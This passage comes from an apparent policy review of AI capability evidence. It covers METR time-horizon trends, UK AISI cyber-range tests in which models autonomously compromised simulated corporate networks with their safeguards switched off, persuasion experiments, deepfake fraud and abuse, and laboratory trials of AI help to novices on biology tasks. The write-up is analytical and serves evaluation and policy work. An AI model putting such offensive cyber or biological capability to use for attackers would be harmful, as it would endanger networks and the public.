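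The mathematics forecast may prove too cautious. The best systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath when it came out in 2024, so GPT-5's result about a year later was a large gain. In late November 2026, the commentator thezvi, in *AI #196*, described a rapid series of AI-assisted proofs, including a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

This is one commentator's account rather than a test result. It can't show whether the forecast was right, because a model that helps a mathematician prove one theorem may still fail many of the benchmark's problems.

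### A worked example: from December 2025 to May 2026

Bengio and colleagues project time horizons by assuming they double every seven months, the average since 2019. METR had already noted in July 2025 that the pace might have sped up to doubling every four months. The projected length after m months is the starting length times 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

The 2026 report gives the length of tasks that AI agents could do with 80% reliability in December 2025 as 25, 30 and 20 to 30 minutes in different places. Starting from 30 minutes, that length would reach about 49 minutes five months later if it doubled every seven months (30 × 2^(5/7)), or about 71 minutes if it doubled every four months (30 × 2^(5/4)).

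On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at 4 hours. That is more than three times the faster projection, and even three hours would have been two and a half times as high. Going from 30 minutes to 4 hours takes three doublings, which would mean one about every seven weeks.

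That pace is probably an overestimate, because the starting figure was already out of date in December. The 2026 report gives 25 minutes at 80% and "just over two hours" at 50%. The second figure fits GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025. Starting the calculation in August gives a slower, less surprising pace.

| | 30 minutes in December 2025 | 30 minutes in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection for May 2026, doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
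| Projection for May 2026, doubling every 4 months | 1 hour 11 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| METR's chart, as Naam reads it | about 4 hours | about 4 hours |

The measured value is still higher than every projection, but it now implies a doubling about every three months. The seven-month doubling time looks wrong from either starting point. Bengio and colleagues expected agents to handle tasks of several hours at 80% reliability by 2027 or 2028, and agents did so on METR's tasks in the first half of 2026.

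Between the two measurements, in January, METR also moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. These changes don't seem large enough to explain an eightfold rise, but a careful comparison would use figures for both models from the same suite and analysis.

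A separate problem affects the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR gave only as at least 16 hours. On the day it added the model, METR warned that its suite cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails, and the original suite had no tasks longer than 16 hours. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon".

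The human completion times are also uncertain. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. METR's data therefore seem better suited to showing how fast AI is improving than exactly what it can do.

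### Real research work

The best evidence on real work comes from AI developers, who have begun to publish how often agents complete their researchers' tasks. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Nobody outside the company has checked these estimates.

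Naam used these records and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations of METR's results give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

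Part of this gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. Naam notes that an expert in a task's field might need as little as a tenth of the time METR's testers took. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained, which is consistent with real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

OpenAI's figures also show that length is a poor guide to difficulty in real work. Its agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes, yet they complete nearly half of those that take two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain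 mistakes that people have to fix.

METR's own newest results are consistent with this. In November 2026 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

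None of this rules out the OECD's accelerating scenario, because AI can speed up research without replacing the researchers. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

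METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this disagreement. Anthropic employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but there is reason not to rely on such estimates, since some programmers have felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

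A pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite asked forecasters how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress in two, a tripling of the pace. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and skilled generalists 8%. A near-doubling at one company over one year falls short of such a tripling, but it is a considerable step towards it.

### Evidence that arrives after the deadline

The first edition of the safety report was out of date before it was published, so it needed a chair's note on OpenAI's o3 model. In it, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He expected consequences for cyber and biological risks, jobs and loss of control, but there was not yet evidence of o3's real-world effects. Readers could tell that the report's risk assessments were probably too low, but they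 had no estimate of the size of the error.

Bengio's team followed it with two interim Key Updates, in October and November 2025. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had gone from a novelty to an everyday tool since January, and that the 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. That is a doubling roughly every four months, yet the full report four months later based its projection on a doubling every seven months.

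A review has a deadline, but it can make its figures easier to update. Each capability figure should come with the model's name, the test date and the version of the test suite. A projection should show at least two growth rates, with the formula, so that a reader in May can redo a calculation from December. The numbers that change fastest could go on a web page that staff revise as results come in, while the printed report explains things that change slowly, such as why tests overstate practical usefulness.

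It would also help if the authors committed in advance to publishing a short revision, in addition to scheduled updates, whenever a result falls outside their projected range or a benchmark reaches its ceiling. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered such a revision in May 2026. Quick revisions leave less time for outside review, so they should probably cover only what has been measured and leave new risk assessments to the full report.

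The report's outlook would still depend on which measurements it followed. In the spring of 2026, METR's chart would have justified raising the 80% horizon from half an hour to about four hours. OpenAI's records of real tasks later that year suggest about a quarter of an hour. Either figure alone would mislead readers about what AI can do, so a review should print both and explain why they differ.

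## Misuse on record: cyberattacks, persuasion and fake content

Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI to break into computer networks, spread propaganda, and make fake recordings and images of real people. The safety reports classify all of this as malicious use, but the evidence for each kind is very different. Government testers can measure how far an AI model gets in a simulated cyberattack. Persuasion researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of volunteers but know much less about real campaigns. Fake content has many documented victims, but nobody knows the total number.

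### How AI helps attackers

Attackers usually pick a target, look for a weakness, use it to get in, and keep their access long enough to steal data or do damage. The weakness may be a software vulnerability (a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse it) or an easily guessed password. Finding a new vulnerability can take a specialist days or weeks. An AI model can read far more code in that time, and an agent can test its own guesses about where the mistakes are.

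Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence in February 2026 that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. However, a system that finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students solved none of the problems in a contest for professionals.

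The most heavily automated attack in the 2026 report became public in November 2025. An AI developer said that someone had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Agents still lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors, so attackers had to supervise them.

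### The Last Ones

This account of what agents couldn't do was out of date within about two months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents the network of a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network and has to take control of all of it, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's new model was the first to complete all 32 steps.

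| Model | Complete runs | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | not reported |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first result for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later one. Small differences in this table mean little, because 3 complete runs in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The table therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview, but it does show that both could sometimes do something no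 earlier model had done.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which is about industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed every time. Because both versions have the same name, a review that cites only "Claude Mythos Preview" could badly misjudge the model's capabilities.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The testers could not say by how much, because their set of tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

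The Last Ones was fairly lenient in other ways. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Zero Energy

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. A model that breaks in must have found a route that the designers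 did not know about.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The number of runs is small, but 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%. These runs were all on one network, so they don't give the success rate on a different one.

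Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which must refer to one quick run. Either way, the attack took far less time than the five months people spent designing, building and securing the range. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian the institute had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer.

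Several features of the test made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder. A mistake in the set-up let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although they had no login details. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have helped the models do more.

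These caveats are compatible because they apply to different claims. The results may well be a lower bound on what the two models can do on a network like this one, but not on their success against a real company with a security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. In his NCSC article *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he argues that the pace of progress changes the risk for every organisation.

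A second set of tests also found a large jump. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so it is not fully independent, but it is a useful check on Zero Energy's perfect scores because the same model failed most of this broader set of problems.

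The risk also depends on who can use such a model. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Its later comparison found a smaller gap, but covers progress only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fakti.bg reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Astra results in 2027. If so, a test without safeguards, which looks unrealistic today, would be a reasonable preview of what anyone could download a year later.

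### Attacks on record

The attacks the NCSC records are much cruder than the ones AISI simulates. Between September 2025 and August 2026 the centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so they don't measure how much of the problem AI causes.

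Since September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the centre as saying that organisations in several sectors have reported attackers using AI agents designed for security testing. The attackers broke into some systems and made some services unavailable. They often ran the agents on cheap open-weight models.

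None of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the agents look for systems accessible from the internet and quickly try weak passwords. They work so fast that a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now come to light within minutes. This fits the NCSC's judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

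Incident records tend to miss skilled attackers, who try to avoid detection. Victims may also be unable to tell whether an intruder used AI. Bengio and colleagues had the same difficulty determining AI's role in the trends of 2024 and 2025. They judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but thought it had played only a secondary role in the rise in data theft. Some of the recorded growth may reflect better detection.

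### Persuasion in experiments

Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which works without people's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument. Researchers disagree about how to separate the two in practice, and in most experiments they don't try. They ask volunteers how strongly they agree with a statement, have them read an AI-written text or chat with a model, and then ask again. Many experiments also include a control group.

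In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments that the 2026 report compares. They had 76,977 people read or discuss an AI model's arguments on political issues. They varied the model, its instructions and its training, and compared conversations with fixed texts. The AI shifted participants' agreement by 12 percentage points. The table also lists some smaller studies.

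| Subject | Participants | Shift after AI content | Shift after human content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 76,977 | 12 points | not tested |
| Policy issues, fixed text | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda, fixed text | 8,221 | 21 points | 23 points |
| Trivia questions, conversation | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Belief in conspiracy theories, conversation | 2,190 | 16.5 points (less belief) | not tested |

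The human propaganda in the third row came from real covert campaigns, and the AI text was almost as effective. The persuasion in the conspiracy study is a kind most people would welcome, and its effect lasted at least two months. The rows are hard to compare because people give up a guess about a trivia question more easily than a political conviction.

A shift of 12 points also does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 on a 100-point agreement scale still disagrees, but less strongly, and may well vote as before.

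Larger models are more persuasive, but the effect of size is modest. One study in the 2026 report found a gain of about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. If that power keeps growing fivefold a year, this would add about 1.3 points a year (1.8 × log₁₀ 5). Further training and better prompts matter more. The United Nations panel cites research in which further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, enough to turn an 8-point shift into one of about 12 points, and better prompts added up to 27%. Small open-weight models could match the persuasiveness of frontier models after such training, so restricting access to the largest models would do little to stop a propagandist.

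The panel adds that raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion to be probable misinformation, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. A developer who rewards a model only for persuading people therefore has no reason to expect it to stay accurate.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence that AI propaganda works on the public. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own systems found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated.

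Bengio and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Getting people to see a campaign's message has always been more expensive than writing it. A volunteer in an experiment gives the model several minutes of attention, whereas a voter scrolls past and also hears from the other side. People may also be slower to change their minds when being wrong would have consequences for them.

The low figures could equally mean that investigators are looking in the wrong place. A company can examine only the accounts on its own service, not what someone does with an open-weight model. Flagged posts are public, but AI models persuade people in private conversations, and AI text that nobody recognises isn't counted. One study of ordinary consumers suggests that the laboratory effects are at least partly real. In that study, complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation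 than those people wrote themselves.

Attribution can be difficult in elections. The UN panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one case, automated phone calls imitated a sitting head of state's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary election. These cases show that campaigners tried to influence voters, but not how many voters believed the fakes. In Romania, the constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The panel attributes the decision to digital interference, but lawyers are still arguing about the case. One disputed factor is how a social media platform's algorithm promoted a candidate, which is a different problem from AI-written propaganda.

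### Fraud and sexual imagery

There are clear individual cases of criminals using AI for fraud. Executives have transferred millions to criminals who used AI to imitate a colleague, and other people have sent smaller sums to someone who sounded like a relative. In one study, listeners mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Warning labels on fake videos helped only a little, raising the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%.

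The usual technical remedy is software that detects fakes, but it performs about 50% worse on fakes in circulation than on the standard collections researchers use to test it. Developers can also mark AI content invisibly when a model produces it, but a skilled person can remove the mark.

Sexual deepfakes mostly harm women and girls. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and the UN panel says about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, including journalists. Some abusers use sexual deepfakes against a current or former partner. Pupils have created images of classmates with "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Many such tools are free and need no technical skill.

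Better detectors would not help most of these victims. A detector could help a bank check whether a voice on the phone is real, but classmates who share a fake nude picture of a girl often know it is fake, and she suffers anyway. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are also harmful whether or not anyone mistakes them for photographs.

The available statistics measure different things. The 96% is a share of videos, so it could stay the same while the number of victims doubled. In another survey, 15% of UK adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes, which measures the audience. The closest thing to a count of victims is a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. In a country of 50 million adults, that rate would mean 1.1 million victims. This number is uncertain because some victims never find out, and some respondents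 may suspect an image that doesn't exist.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from incident databases, such as the OECD's. The number of incidents they record is rising, but they include only cases that somebody reported. Companies that have lost money to a fake executive are often too embarrassed to say so, and a teenager may fear that reporting a fake image will spread it further. More press interest would also raise the count, even if nothing else changed.

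The UN panel says in its review that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is increasing exponentially, while Bengio and colleagues say in theirs that reported incidents are rising but the overall prevalence is unclear. Both statements can be correct if the panel means the material that investigators find. A government deciding how many investigators to hire would still want to know what share of the total they find.

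### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

It helps to write the total harm from a kind of misuse as a product:

harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage per success

Capability tests such as Zero Energy help estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed under the conditions of the test. Incident records show that some attempts have succeeded and what damage they did. Estimating the total harm requires prevalence data, such as a repeated survey of victims.

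The attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026 show how much a test can miss. AI agents guess weak passwords no more easily than older programs do, but they let attackers try far more targets at low cost. More attempts cause more harm, though the chance of success on any one target may stay the same. A minister who had read only about Zero Energy might worry mainly about original attacks on well-protected networks and neglect the passwords. Reading only the incident reports would lead the minister to get the passwords fixed, but would give no warning of what open-weight models may do in 2027.

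A new capability test for sexual imagery would add very little, because free tools can already make convincing pictures. The missing evidence is a survey that asks the same questions every year. For persuasion, experiments have measured the chance of success reasonably well, but almost nothing is known about the number of attempts. A review would overstate the risk, perhaps badly, if it treated a 12-point laboratory effect as an estimate of what propaganda does to an election. It would probably understate the risk if it treated the 1% of flagged posts as the full extent of AI propaganda.

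### Firefox, attackers and defenders

The product above also leaves out anyone who uses AI to prevent the harm. This is a serious omission in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same models as attackers.

In April 2026, AI developers, technology companies and financial institutions began using the newest models to find and repair software flaws before attackers found them. The UN panel reports that within weeks the models had found many previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run that section of code 5 million times without detecting the flaw.

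Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, provides the most striking number. In 2025 its developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month, and in April 2026 they fixed 423. (The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but its own figures imply 14 to 21 times as many fixes, an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%.)

Reviewers who covered only dangerous capabilities or only benefits could not tell who gained from this. They would report either that AI can find hundreds of holes in a browser that millions of people use, or that Firefox has become much safer.

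An invented example shows why. Suppose a browser has 1,000 hidden flaws, and attackers know 10 of them. With AI they find 100. If the developers fix 423 of the 1,000, and the attackers' flaws are a random sample, about 58 of those 100 still work, and the attackers are much better off than before. If the developers fix 950, only 5 still work and the attackers have lost ground. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox really had in April, so 423 fixes are compatible with either outcome. (Similar models probably find similar flaws, which would help the developers, because they would tend to repair exactly the ones that attackers were about to find.)

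Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which let defenders look for vulnerabilities first. That head start lasts until attackers have a comparable model, and it most helps organisations that can fix flaws quickly. Firefox users get security fixes automatically, but a hospital or power company may depend on old equipment that no longer gets them. Careful organisations can also be slower than attackers to adopt AI, because there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools.

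Defenders may therefore gain the advantage in web browsers in the same year that attackers gain it in hospitals. To find out, a review would need to compare how many flaws defenders fix with how long users take to install the fixes and how many flaws attackers exploit first.

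## Misuse not yet observed: biological weapons and a laboratory trial with novices

There is no known case of a biological attack carried out with the help of AI, so a review has no incident records to count or victims to survey, as it does for fraud and cyberattacks. But an attack with a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than any misuse of AI so far. Researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to such an attack. The most thorough test is a 2025 trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with access to AI chatbots.

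### Who AI might help, and with what

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it without getting caught. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI can help mainly with information, by gathering scattered facts, writing out procedures and suggesting why an experiment failed. It can also pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory. But it can't supply equipment or regulated materials, and a novice still has to carry out complex procedures by hand. Chemical weapons raise similar questions, though evaluators have paid less attention to them.

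Novices outnumber trained biologists but need a lot of help, whereas a small improvement might be enough for a biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists still disagree about which of these groups AI helps most.

Few people want to carry out such an attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". People who do want to rarely have the necessary expertise and resources, and the worry is that AI could give them the expertise.

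Whether AI could help a novice make a biological weapon depends on how much a lack of laboratory experience would hinder them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that it would hinder them little, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Other biologists think the need for practical skill is a serious obstacle. The 2025 trial was designed to test what novices can do in a laboratory.

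### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

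An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

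The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

On parts of the work, the AI group did somewhat better. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely. (They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned one.)

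### Four people against five

With one more success in the AI group, the two groups would have tied. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with very different effects.

It helps to ask what a trial of this size would have found if AI really doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The calculation below is not from the paper. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

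n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For rates of 0.066 and 0.132, n is about 320, more than four times the size of the actual groups. If AI doubled novices' success rate, a trial with groups of 76 and 77 would find a significant difference only a little over a quarter of the time.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at 36%. Their figure is higher mainly because they used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

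The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI was probably below about 13% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), far below the 40% the researchers had planned for. A review could fairly report that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent at this work within eight weeks, but not that they made no difference.

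The trial also does not show how likely a novice would be to succeed in making a weapon. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. This made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks or learn to use AI better than the volunteers did.

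### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

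On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the newest models without a human 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The laboratory result may have been disappointing because manual skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models may also have given bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

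In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, tried to separate the two explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right components and method before any manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people who had requested the right components. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most people failed at the manual work.

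The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right components and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. This rate may be too high for the whole group, because those who made the right choices were probably more capable than the rest. Even so, much of the failure happened before the work required manual skill.

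This affects how long the trial's result will hold, because a better model can correct bad advice, while a lack of manual skill would limit novices for as long as they had to do the work themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that future trials could therefore find a larger effect. That is plausible, though answering a recorded question correctly is easier than guiding a novice through eight weeks of experiments.

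### Trials with newer models

By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a completed laboratory trial with that year's models. A member of the 2025 trial's team writes in a METR (2026) post that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running two such trials a year, independent of any company's release schedule.

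In the newer studies, people write plans instead. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model for Amazon. Volunteers with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

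The researchers defined material uplift in advance as an improvement over public tools that was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed it only for radiological attacks. In the other fields, too, the model's instructions sometimes matched those of an expert teacher, but people's plans did not show a confirmed improvement. Reviewers who looked only at the quality of the model's answers would have missed that difference.

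Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller study in which novices planned a biological task on paper with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. The company says the small sample and one extreme result mean it "can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". That conclusion looks too strong, because the study compared two AI models and had no group working without AI, and a small sample with an outlier usually leaves the answer unknown. The conclusion would be reasonable if all the plans were clearly unworkable, but that would be evidence about plans rather than laboratory work. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

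### Safeguards before proof

Developers that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 did so without waiting for laboratory evidence. Their safety frameworks tie these safeguards to levels of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning.

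The trial does not show that these precautions were unnecessary, because its groups were too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success and it did not test trained biologists. The METR piece argues that filters take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a danger will be too late. It also argues that a company can tolerate some delay if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards on a released model. This second argument does not hold for open-weight models.

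A trial can give developers a better idea of how much a filter reduces the risk of misuse, but it can't settle how many legitimate questions the filter should be allowed to block.

### How much space should a review give it?

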